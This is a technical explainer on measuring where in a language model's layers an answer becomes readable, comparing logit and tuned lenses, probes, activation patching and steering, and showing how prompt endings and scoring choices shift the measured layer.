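# Prompt confounds in locating where language models read out answers

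## What is the readout layer of an answer, and how is it measured?

A large language model produces text one token at a time. For each new token, it passes the prompt through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and makes its prediction from the output of the last layer. Researchers often ask where in the stack an answer first appears. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of France, "Paris" might be detectable halfway up the stack or only near the end. The readout layer is the first layer at which a stated method, applied at a stated position in the prompt, finds the answer by a stated criterion. Researchers use it to compare easy tasks with hard ones, choose where to intervene in a model, and estimate how many layers a model could skip.

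Changing the wording or layout of the prompt also changes this number, sometimes without changing how the model works out the answer. Understanding how that can happen requires knowing fairly precisely what each measurement does.

### Tokens, positions and layers

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "Colosseum" takes up four of them in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for people new to these methods. Each token occupies one position, and at each position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ makes this update:

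$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention output is added, and the formula omits some rescaling steps. Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Since layers only add to the stream, the states at neighbouring layers tend to be very similar, which causes problems later.

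Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Appending "Answer:" to a question therefore leaves the states at the question's positions unchanged, provided the tokenizer still splits the question the same way. The suffix adds new positions, so the final position, where researchers usually measure, is now the colon instead of the question mark. By contrast, a command word at the start of a prompt can affect the states at every later position.

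After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but only the prediction at the final position extends the text.

### Reading a state: the logit lens and the probe

The logit lens runs that last step early. It takes the state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it had come out of the last layer:

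$$z_t^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Hu (2026) uses this form in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*. Barez and colleagues write it without the normalisation, which is fine as shorthand, but including it makes the lens reproduce the model's output exactly at the last layer. The lens may not decode earlier layers correctly, because they need not store information in the arrangement the output layer expects. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tokens from outside the thousand most frequent dominate the lens's top predictions in early layers, and attributes this to the lens failing to decode those states. So if "Paris" is missing from the lens's top predictions at layer 5, that is weak evidence that layer 5 doesn't hold it.

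A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's states. The researcher runs many prompts, saves the state at one layer and one position, labels each state with the property of interest and fits, in the linear case,

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $g$ is typically a softmax over the possible labels. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Because the probe learns its own mapping, it can pick up information that the lens misses. It can also pick up too much. A flexible enough classifier can score well on noise, so a common check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and to report the difference between the two accuracies. A low score is ambiguous as well, since either the information is absent or the probe is too weak to extract it.

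Both tools establish that an answer is decodable, meaning that someone outside the model can recover it from a state, but they don't establish that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues point out that decodable information may be left over from earlier processing.

### Changing a state: activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses an activation by intervening on it. The method requires three runs and two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. Lincroft and colleagues, for example, use "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of".

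1. In the donor run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the recipient run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt undisturbed.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position the researcher overwrites the state with the one from the donor run. Everything downstream then proceeds normally.

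If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced state carried something that the model uses to tell the two cases apart. To put a number on the shift, let $M$ be the logit difference between the two answers at the final position, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The recovery score is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

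A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it transferred the whole difference. The score exceeds 1 if the patch overshoots the donor and is negative if it pushes the answer the wrong way. If the two runs hardly differ, the denominator is close to zero and $R$ can take almost any value. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, leave the score unclipped and check that the denominator never comes near zero. They also replace the single logit difference with the log-probability of the complete answer, so that a multi-token number isn't judged by its first token alone.

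As an example with invented numbers, suppose a four-layer model has $M_{\text{donor}} = 6$ and $M_{\text{recipient}} = -4$, so the gap to recover is 10. The researcher patches one layer at a time, at either the last token of the landmark's name or the final position.

| State patched after | $M_{\text{patched}}$, landmark name | $R$ | $M_{\text{patched}}$, final position | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
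| Layer 1 | 5 | 0.9 | −4 | 0.0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 0.8 | −3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 3 | −2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Layer 4 | −4 | 0.0 | 6 | 1.0 |

For example, at layer 3 and the final position, $R = (4 - (-4))/10 = 0.8$. The natural reading is that the landmark's position carries the distinction through layer 2 and the final position takes it over at layer 3. The architecture fixes both values in the last row, whatever the model has computed. No attention remains after layer 4, so a change at the landmark's position cannot reach the final position, while replacing the last state at the final position substitutes the donor's output. A patching curve at the final position therefore always ends at 1, and its informative feature is the layer where it moves away from 0.

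Niu and colleagues studied two vision-language models reading bar charts. When they swapped the entries in a chart's legend, patching the legend's positions restored the answer best in early layers. Patching the prompt words that name the data series worked best in middle layers, and patching the final position worked best in late layers. They note that these results do not by themselves prove that information moved from one position to the next. To test for that, they restored the legend states and then, at a deeper layer, reset the series words to their values before the patch. The reset weakened the effect of the first patch.

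### What counts as "first"

Each method produces a curve over layers, so researchers need a rule for picking the readout layer from it. Common choices are the first layer above a threshold, the layer with the steepest rise, the peak, and the first layer after which the top token stays fixed.

The choice can matter as much as the method. *Darkness Visible* tabulates, for 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer language model, how often the logit lens ranks the right next token first. In *Darkness Visible* (2026) this accuracy climbs from 3.0% at layer 0 to 39.0% at layer 11. Applying several rules to those same figures gives:

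| Criterion | Layer |
|---|---|
| First layer above 10% accuracy | 6 |
| First layer above half the final accuracy | 8 |
| Steepest rise from one layer to the next | 9 |
| First layer with 90% of the gain over layer 0 | 11 |
| Peak | 11 |

That is a spread of five layers out of twelve, from one method on one set of tokens. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, ran into a similar spread when they probed a 28-layer model for the emotion in its input. Their probe reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20 and its best accuracy at layer 27. (The logit lens put the emotion word among its top fifty candidates at layer 23, so changing the method moves the layer too.)

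An average over tokens also hides individual tokens that come and go. *Darkness Visible* repeats its count with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. About 47% of tokens have the right prediction on top at some layer, but only 39% have it there at the end. For roughly one token in twelve, then, the right answer reaches first place and loses it again. A rule that asks when the answer first comes out on top will count those cases as found. Hu's "settling layer" does not, because it requires the top token to stay put:

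$$\ell_t^{*} = \min\{\ell : \text{the top token at every layer from } \ell \text{ upward equals the top token at the last layer}\}$$

Hu found that across six open models, between 33% and 85% of generated tokens settle in the top quarter of the layers. Settling is also a limited measure, because it is defined by whatever token the model finally emits, whether or not that token is correct.

The measured readout layer also depends on which tokens the answer is ranked against. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks only the tokens for the four options of a multiple-choice question, so the correct option can come first even when an unrelated word has a higher logit than all four. A rule that ranks the full vocabulary would count the same state as not yet having the answer.

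A layer's score can cross the threshold by chance. A common precaution is to require the score to stay above the threshold for a few consecutive layers, but neighbouring layers share most of their content, so a chance high score at one layer tends to come with high scores at the layers around it. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic curves in which a weak signal began at stage 20 of 65. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring stages, a rule requiring three consecutive stages above the threshold reported an onset at stage 1, while a rule requiring five reported the correct stage. The paper also tested both rules on probe curves from a real network after shuffling the labels, so that any onset was false. The three-stage rule reported an onset in 12 to 17% of these curves and the five-stage rule in 4 to 7%, against an intended 5%. That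 network predicts protein structures, so the five-stage rule would need to be recalibrated for a language model. The same problem applies to language models, though, because they have the same additive residual stream.

### The position has to be named as well

Where an answer can be read out depends on token position as well as layer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) kept the layer fixed and varied the token position. They had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers, and trained a small probe to recover the final answer from the last layer's states. The probe's accuracy was 18%, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. It rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after.

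Whether the answer is readable at layer 32 of this model therefore depends on which token is measured. Part of the reason is that a model's last-layer state has to favour a word just before the model writes it. A measurement at the final position is always taken just before the next word, so the reading will be high in late layers if that word is the answer. If the prompt leads the model to open with some other word, the reading may not be high, however well the model has worked out the answer.

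Patching studies show the same dependence. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) swaps the keyword of an instruction between prompts and finds a clear depth beyond which the swap rarely changes the answer. Effects at the position where the answer forms appear only after that depth and are weaker.

### Decodable, causally traceable, and actually said

A lens or probe result, a patching result and the model's output are separate kinds of evidence, and in practice they sometimes disagree. An answer is decodable if a lens or probe can recover it from a hidden state, and causally traceable if intervening on that state changes the model's answer.

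In a demonstration in *PatchLens*, the logit lens is applied to the layer-20 state of the token "Tower" and ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third. Yet patching that state into the Colosseum prompt makes the model answer "Paris". A researcher who relied on the lens's top token would have concluded that the state did not yet contain the answer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers trained to count objects in images. In the middle layers, the states at the object positions affect the predicted count, even though probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from those states with over 90% accuracy, but patching them no longer changes the prediction. By then attention has moved the count to other positions, and probes can still read the copy that remains at the objects. Attention also moves information between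 positions in language models.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) reports the largest comparison between what models represent internally and what they output. It tested 18 open models on 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten cultures. A probe on the models' internal states for a figure's name identified the figure's culture with 79% accuracy on average. When asked directly for the name that fills a given role in a given culture, the models gave the right one 26% of the time.

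Those two figures are hard to compare directly because the probe picks one label out of ten, while the model has to produce a specific and often rare name. A classifier using only the spelling of the names also reached 60%. To address part of this problem, the experimenters turned the question into a multiple choice among the ten cultures' figures for the same role, and accuracy rose from 26% to 67%. This change removed more than three quarters of the original difference, though some real gap between multiple choice and free naming remains.

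### One pair of prompts, two explanations

Suppose someone wants to know whether two-step questions resolve later in the stack than simple ones, and compares these prompts:

- "What is the capital of France? Answer:"
- "What is the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands?"

Suppose we apply the logit lens at the final position, take the settling layer as the readout layer, and find that "Paris" settles at layer 20 and "Rome" at layer 27. The obvious explanation for the seven-layer difference is the extra step from the Colosseum to Italy.

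But the prompts differ in both the number of facts they require and how they end. One requires a single fact and ends in "Answer:", so the answer is a natural next token. The other requires two linked facts and ends in a question mark, after which a model might well continue with a line break or "The capital". In that case, the lens is applied at a position where the model is predicting something other than "Rome", and for that reason alone "Rome" may appear late or never. The ending is a confound because it varies with the number of steps and could produce the difference by itself.

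Chelombitko and colleagues found that the chat template of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, made the lens show "Here" at every layer, and they had to use the bare prompt to see anything else. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) adds a phrase that invites step-by-step reasoning to the end of multiple-choice questions. This phrase moves probability from the answer labels to words that would begin an explanation, but the answer can still be read linearly from late layers.

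Even if the prompt's ending does explain the seven-layer delay, the lens reading alone is compatible with two explanations. The answer might be present in the state at the usual depth but outranked by another token, which would make the delay an artefact of the measurement. Or the model might route the information differently, bringing the answer to the final position only when the answer should come next. Because attention is causal, adding "Answer:" cannot alter any state within the question, so any effect of the suffix must occur at the positions it adds. To narrow the explanation further, the experimenter needs at least the two prompts missing from the comparison: the simple question ending in a question mark, and the two-step question ending in "Answer:".

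## Why do different methods give different layers for the same prompt?

In the comparison of the France and Colosseum prompts, the two answers settled seven layers apart. In some recent experiments, the readout layer moved at least that far when the prompt stayed the same and only the method changed.

### Patching: one set of runs, three layers

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, applied activation patching to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 36-layer model. One of their tasks describes a goal, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family or becoming a top chef, and asks whether it is short-term or long-term. For 160 pairs of prompts with opposite answers, they patched the residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time. They scored each patched run separately by how much the donor's answer gained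 in log-probability, how much the recipient's answer lost, and the logit difference between the two answers. The table gives the first layer at which each score reaches a given share of the full effect. A range means the layer depended on which answer the donor run had.

| Share of the full effect | Donor's answer gains | Logit difference | Recipient's answer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20–21 | 21 | 21–23 |
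| 50% | 22 | 24 | 25–27 |
| 90% | 26–27 | 31–32 | 32–35 |

All three columns describe the same runs of the same model, but the halfway point ranges from layer 22 to layer 27 across them, and the 90% points are up to nine layers apart. Patching in the donor's state makes the donor's answer likely at a shallower layer than it makes the recipient's answer unlikely. The middle column is in effect an average of the outer two, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

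Current practice on choices like this comes largely from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). At the time, researchers commonly produced the recipient run in one of two ways. They either added random noise to the embeddings of the key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower", to remove the information about the prompt's subject, or swapped in a matched prompt about the Colosseum.

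The choice between noise and a matched prompt changed the conclusion about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign that recall happens there. With a matched prompt, the peak hardly stood out. Across settings, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with a matched prompt.

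Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they have some evidence from a different task. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a few attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name "Mary" to the output. On normal prompts these heads give 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct them then recovers only about half of the logit difference, whereas the same restoration after a matched swap recovers all of it. This suggests that the noise damaged parts of the model that the patch relied on. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the matched swap gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate.

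The choice of metric also mattered. On the factual prompts with noise, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last token of the subject with its middle tokens. The last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability but 0.77 times their effect when measured by logit difference, so changing the metric alone reversed the order of the two positions. Probability also can't fall below zero. If the recipient run gives the right answer a probability of 3%, no patch can lower it by more than three percentage points, and a component that works against the right answer is easy to miss. Zhang and Nanda missed one attention head in the John-and-Mary task for this reason until they switched to logit difference.

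Methods also differ in how many layers they patch together. Patching three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers at once gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of patching them one at a time. The single-layer peak, at layer 15, was fairly weak. The layer-16 peak came from windows of five layers, so it also reflects their combined effect.

Zhang and Nanda, who tested models of up to six billion parameters, recommended using matched prompts wherever they exist, measuring logit difference rather than probability, and patching single layers before windows of layers. The 2026 patching studies discussed here follow the first recommendation and add to the others. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report both log-probabilities alongside the logit difference, Niu and colleagues score the complete answer, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also requires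 a patch to outperform mismatched donors and randomly chosen attention heads. Noise remains a fallback for prompts that have no counterpart of the same length.

### One position or all of them

The goal-classification experiment also shows that patching a single position can miss a layer's effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the whole residual stream and, separately, only what each layer's attention adds to it. At the final position, attention at layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 had the main effects. Attention at layer 18 had no visible effect at any single position, but when they replaced its output at all 34 positions of the prompt together, it was one of the four strongest attention layers, excluding layer 0.

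The MLP results changed more. At the final position, layers 27, 28 and 31 contributed consistently. With all positions patched, layers 18, 8 and 10 contributed most, probably because they make small contributions at many tokens, each too weak to detect alone. These earlier layers process the description of the goal at other positions, so an experimenter who looked only at the final position would wrongly conclude that nothing relevant happens before about layer 20.

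Replacing the complete residual stream at every position gives a recovery score of 1 at every layer, because the rest of the computation is then the same as in the donor run. Patching all positions is therefore informative only when it replaces part of what a layer does, such as its attention output. Even then, the first layer scores very high because replacing its output is largely the same as replacing the words, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, replacing states at all positions sometimes pushed the output in the opposite direction from patching the answer position. A complete swap between aligned runs could not do that, so the replacement was presumably incomplete or misaligned. Runs are easy to misalign when recordings differ in length.

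### Why an intermediate state can look empty through a lens

The logit lens applies the output layer to a state that later layers have not yet transformed. Suppose the output layer reads "Paris" along one direction, but at layer 12 the model stores the same information along a perpendicular direction, which layers 13 to 20 then rotate into place. At layer 12 this information adds nothing to the lens's score for "Paris", although the state contains everything needed to produce the answer. This would not be unusual, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the statistical structure of the states differs more between layers that are further apart, and that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

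The remedy is to translate the state before decoding it. Three lenses fit the same formula and differ in the translation $T_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(T_\ell(h))\big)$$

- The raw logit lens leaves the state as it is, $T_\ell(h) = h$.
- The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), uses $T_\ell(h) = A_\ell h + b_\ell$, with $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ trained so that the reading at layer $\ell$ matches the model's final prediction.
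- The Jacobian lens uses $T_\ell(h) = J_\ell h$, where $J_\ell$ is the average effect that a small change in the state at layer $\ell$ has on the last layer's states, at the same position and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and averaged over a thousand prompts.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gave a purpose-built twelve-layer model the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completes with "worst". Through the raw lens, the parts of the model that produce this word are legible only at layers 9 to 11. Through a tuned lens, they are legible from layer 3, where one unit already promotes "worst", and at layer 5 another decodes to "opposite". This six-layer difference comes from a single prompt, and the lens may not explain all of it,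 because the raw readings all come from the final position while some of the tuned readings come from whichever earlier position was most relevant. "Worst" also reaches first place only in the last three layers, so a settling-layer criterion would have given a much smaller difference.

The shifts are smaller in larger tests. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested prompts about arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies, and found that answers emerge two to five layers earlier through a tuned lens. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can stand in for closed ones, replacing the raw lens with a tuned one made no notable difference on a hundred prompts from a yes/no question set. That check used one training seed and only some of the layers.

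The tuned lens may place an answer too early, because it learns to predict the final output from anything in the state that correlates with it. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, it tends to skip those steps and show the answer. With the Colosseum question, a state that holds "Italy" but not yet "Rome" could already decode as "Rome", because training rewarded that guess. The raw lens, by contrast, tends to place an answer too late.

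The Jacobian lens avoids that training objective, but it measures something slightly different, namely what the state disposes the model to say at this position or any later one. In one example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens shows "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of "crookedly". A criterion that requires the answer to stay on top through the last layer would miss the "seven". The lens's readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

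Whether the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens depends on the model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested whether each lens could distinguish dogs from cats using the states at image patches. In one large model, the Jacobian lens worked from the first layer onward, while the logit lens did not work reliably until about layer 50. In three Qwen models, the Jacobian lens was weak and the logit lens worked better, in late layers. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 at all eleven layers tested, including after a refit on 150 sequences.

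The two lenses can also agree. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and put a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. The logit lens can read both numbers and their sum from the states at and after the dots. For each value, a Jacobian lens peaked at the same layer and position as the logit lens, with accuracy within two percentage points. This is good evidence that the peaks do not depend on the lens, but weaker evidence about where the values first appear, because the logit lens works best at its peak and the two lenses diverge mainly in earlier layers. Brauer and colleagues also ranked only numbers against each other, which excludes the unrelated words that often fill the logit lens's readings in early layers.

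### When a probe does the work itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn part of the task. For example, a flexible probe that reads capitals from prompts naming a country can memorise which capital goes with which country. It can then output "Paris" even if the state at layer 3 contains only "France".

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, called a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The language model cannot have computed these labels because they are random, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. In ELMo, an older language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate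 at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective. For the capitals, a control task would pair every country with a random city. If the probe learns the random pairs at layer 3 as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real pairs shows only that the country is present at that layer.

Billa found one of the largest gaps between two methods on the same prompts, using the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B. One method used a small nonlinear network, trained to correct the state before the output layer decodes it. The other, the raw lens, decoded the state without this correction. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the corrected reading was right more than half the time from layer 1, while the raw lens first passed 10% at layer 19, a gap of eighteen layers. The gap was fifteen layers for geography, ten for arithmetic, and zero for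 word forms and analogies.

Billa takes the gap to mean that the model encodes the answer early in a nonlinear form. That may be right, but the network could also have learned in training that Thursday follows Wednesday. On geography, the network reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, while the model's own answers were right 60% of the time. Either the model encodes much more geography than its answers show, or the network learned some of it in training. A control task would help distinguish these explanations.

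### Decodable at every layer, steerable at few

Steering tests a layer by changing its state. The experimenter averages the layer's states over prompts with a chosen answer, subtracts the average over the other prompts, adds the result to the layer's state during a new run, and measures how much more likely the chosen answer becomes.

Billa compared this with a plain linear probe, which scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B for all five kinds of prompt. Steering the sequence prompts at their best layer raised the probability of the chosen answer by 35 percentage points, but steering them at the probe's best layer raised it by only 0.4. The gap was smaller for arithmetic, where the probe's best layer gave 11.3 of the 13.0 points available, and for geography, where it gave 3.4 of 8.4.

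Billa attributes the flat accuracy to the 2,304 dimensions of the state, which give a linear classifier room to separate almost any two groups. A simpler reason may be class imbalance. The probe appears to have had to separate prompts with the chosen answer from the rest, and for sequences, only 10 of 433 prompts had that answer, "November". Always guessing "something else" would score 98%. In either case, the curve is so flat that its highest point is weak evidence about depth.

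The layer where the raw logit lens was most accurate was a much better guide to the best steering layer, usually matching it or coming within one layer. The tuned lens did worse for four of the five kinds of prompt, and for arithmetic, steering at the layer it indicated gave no gain. The raw lens has a built-in advantage here, since steering with a fixed direction works best when the output layer can already read that direction.

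In a study of temporal preference, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a probe for whether the model favours short-term or long-term options peaked at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The choice may be largely settled by layer 26, leaving few layers in which steering could change it. On Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, steering had no effect in the early layers, where the probe already scored well. The best steering layer therefore can't be found by shifting the probe's peak by a fixed number of layers.

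### What question each layer answers

| Method | Question that its layer answers |
|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Where is the answer already in the form the output layer reads? |
| Tuned lens | Where does the state make the final output predictable? |
| Jacobian lens | Where does the state dispose the model to say the answer, now or later? |
| Probe with a control task | Where can an outside classifier recover the answer without memorising it? |
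| Patching the final position | From which layer does the final position carry what distinguishes the two prompts? |
| Patching one layer's attention or MLP output everywhere | Does this layer contribute to the difference at any position? |
| Steering | Where does adding a fixed direction change the answer? |

Using the same method on two prompts cancels its bias only if the bias is equally large for both. Answering the Colosseum question involves an intermediate step, "Italy", that the France question lacks. A tuned lens that skips from "Italy" to "Rome" would show the Colosseum answer several layers earlier, but would show "Paris" at roughly the same layer as before. The seven-layer gap would then shrink even though the prompts and the model were the same.

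## How does the end of the prompt change where the answer appears?

A prompt that asks "What is the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands?" can end at the question mark, or it can continue with "Answer:" or "Let's think step by step." A model that can work out "Rome" would begin its reply differently in each case. The logit lens at the final position mostly shows how the reply will begin, so for the same question the answer can appear in an early layer, in a late layer or not at all.

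### What the last state has to predict

Training penalises a language model at every position for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. The last-layer state at each position is used only to predict that token, since no attention follows it. In lower layers, a position can also hold information that later positions will use, but towards the top, training favours information that helps predict the next token.

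| Ending | Likely next token | Where "Rome" appears in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "...stands?" | A line break or "The" | A few tokens in, after "The capital is" |
| "...stands? Answer:" | "Rome" | At once |
| "...stands? Let's think step by step." | "The" or "First" | After an explanation |

Suppose the model would answer the bare question with "The capital is Rome." At the question mark, "Rome" may rank high in some middle layer and then drop as "The" becomes the top prediction. Once the model has written "The capital is", the next token is "Rome", and the lens will show it at the position of "is". Adding "Answer:" to the prompt makes "Rome" the next token at the colon instead.

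The step-by-step ending is harder to interpret because there are two possible reasons a lens might show no "Rome" at the final position. The model may have already computed the answer, but the lens misses it because the next token is again an ordinary opening word. Or the model may not have computed the answer yet, because it will work out "Italy" in writing first.

Probes can be affected too. Han and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-4B's written reasoning just before it named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to recover the candidate about to appear and another to recover the eventual answer. On the last layer's states, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, where chance was 19%. The same pattern held from layer 20 of 32 upward. In an exploratory test, they replaced the layer-20 state with one from just before a different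 candidate's name. The model then named that candidate 70% of the time, but its eventual answer almost never changed.

But probes sometimes do better on the final answer than on the next word. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by only 23. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

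*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed for the final answer at the first five tokens of a model's reasoning. Probes worked best at layers between the middle and the top of the stack, and the main analysis uses layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in another. This would be expected if information about the next word replaces information about the answer near the top, although the paper links the result to earlier findings that middle layers carry richer meaning.

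The Jacobian lens should depend less on how the prompt ends, since it averages a state's effect on the next output and later ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) sorts the lens's readings into predictions of the next few tokens and predictions of important concepts. If the prompt ends with the question mark, the lens could therefore show both "The" and "Rome" there.

### Asking for reasoning but scoring the first token

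*Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* measured the effect of changing how the prompt ends. The main experiment tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 4,241 test questions in ScienceQA, a set of science questions, some with images, that each have two to five lettered options. In the direct condition, the prompt ended after the options, and the scorer picked the option letter with the highest logit. The reasoning-prefix condition added "Let me think step by step." and scored the letters in the same way, before the model had written anything. In a third condition, the model wrote out its reasoning, and the scorer took the answer from that text.

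For each ending, the experimenters also trained a linear probe to pick the right option from the last-layer state at the final position.

| Ending | Model's own choice of letter | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 80.8% | 84.3% |
| "Reasoning:" | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| "Let me think step by step." | 45.5% | 78.9% |
| The same phrase, scored after the model has reasoned | 75.2% | – |

The full phrase lowered the model's score by 35 points but the probe's by only about 5. Most of the model's drop therefore comes from failing to read out an answer that the state still contains. The remaining 5 points may reflect a real change in what reaches the final position.

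The short cue "Reasoning:" did little harm, which the paper attributes to the cue inviting continuation less strongly than the full phrase. But the two also differ in length and punctuation, and the colon makes the cue look like a label, as it does in "Answer:", so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

With the full phrase, the model's choices depended little on the contents of the options. It chose the first option 94% of the time even after the experimenters shuffled the contents, although that option was correct only 40% of the time.

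On the questions with images, the phrase cut the total probability of the option letters about fourteenfold. The total probability of a fixed list of words that commonly open an explanation, such as "First" and "Let", rose from 4% to 15%. This shift alone can't explain the fall in accuracy, because dividing every letter's probability by fourteen would leave their order unchanged, and the order did change. Retraining only the output layer on 3,000 examples raised accuracy with the phrase from 45.5% to 70.9%. Much of the missing information was therefore in the state, in a form that the original output layer did not read correctly.

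Even in the direct condition, the letters had a combined probability of only about two in a hundred million, and the right letter ranked about 5,000th in the vocabulary on average. A logit lens that ranks the whole vocabulary would usually have missed the answer under both endings, but a lens that ranks only the letters would have found it 81% of the time under one of them. Ending a prompt after the options is therefore not equivalent to ending it after "Answer:".

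The experimenters trained probes at different layers on 400 of the questions to find where the two conditions diverge. Under both endings, accuracy stayed near chance through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply. The gap between the endings widened only in the late layers, where the answer becomes readable at the final position. The probes provide little evidence about earlier layers, because two probes near chance cannot differ much in accuracy. The phrase might also have changed earlier processing in ways that these probes don't detect.

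The effect varied widely. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the same model lost 54 points. Another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, lost only 3 points on the ScienceQA questions with images. On the MMBench benchmark, the phrase raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 93% to 99%.

### Does this carry over to text models?

The fall in accuracy does not depend on images. More than half of the ScienceQA questions have no image, and the paper's totals imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 78% to 46%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a vision-language model, but when it reads plain text it produces its answer in the same way as a text model.

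Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a related mismatch in text models in *My Answer is C*. The option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the one the model chooses in its written reply, which may open with a word like "Sure". This happened even when the prompt told the model to start with the option letter.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that the first token can also look like an answer when it isn't one. If a model is about to write "A possible answer could be C", its first token is "A". A logit lens search for option letters would count this as option A and could assign it a readout layer.

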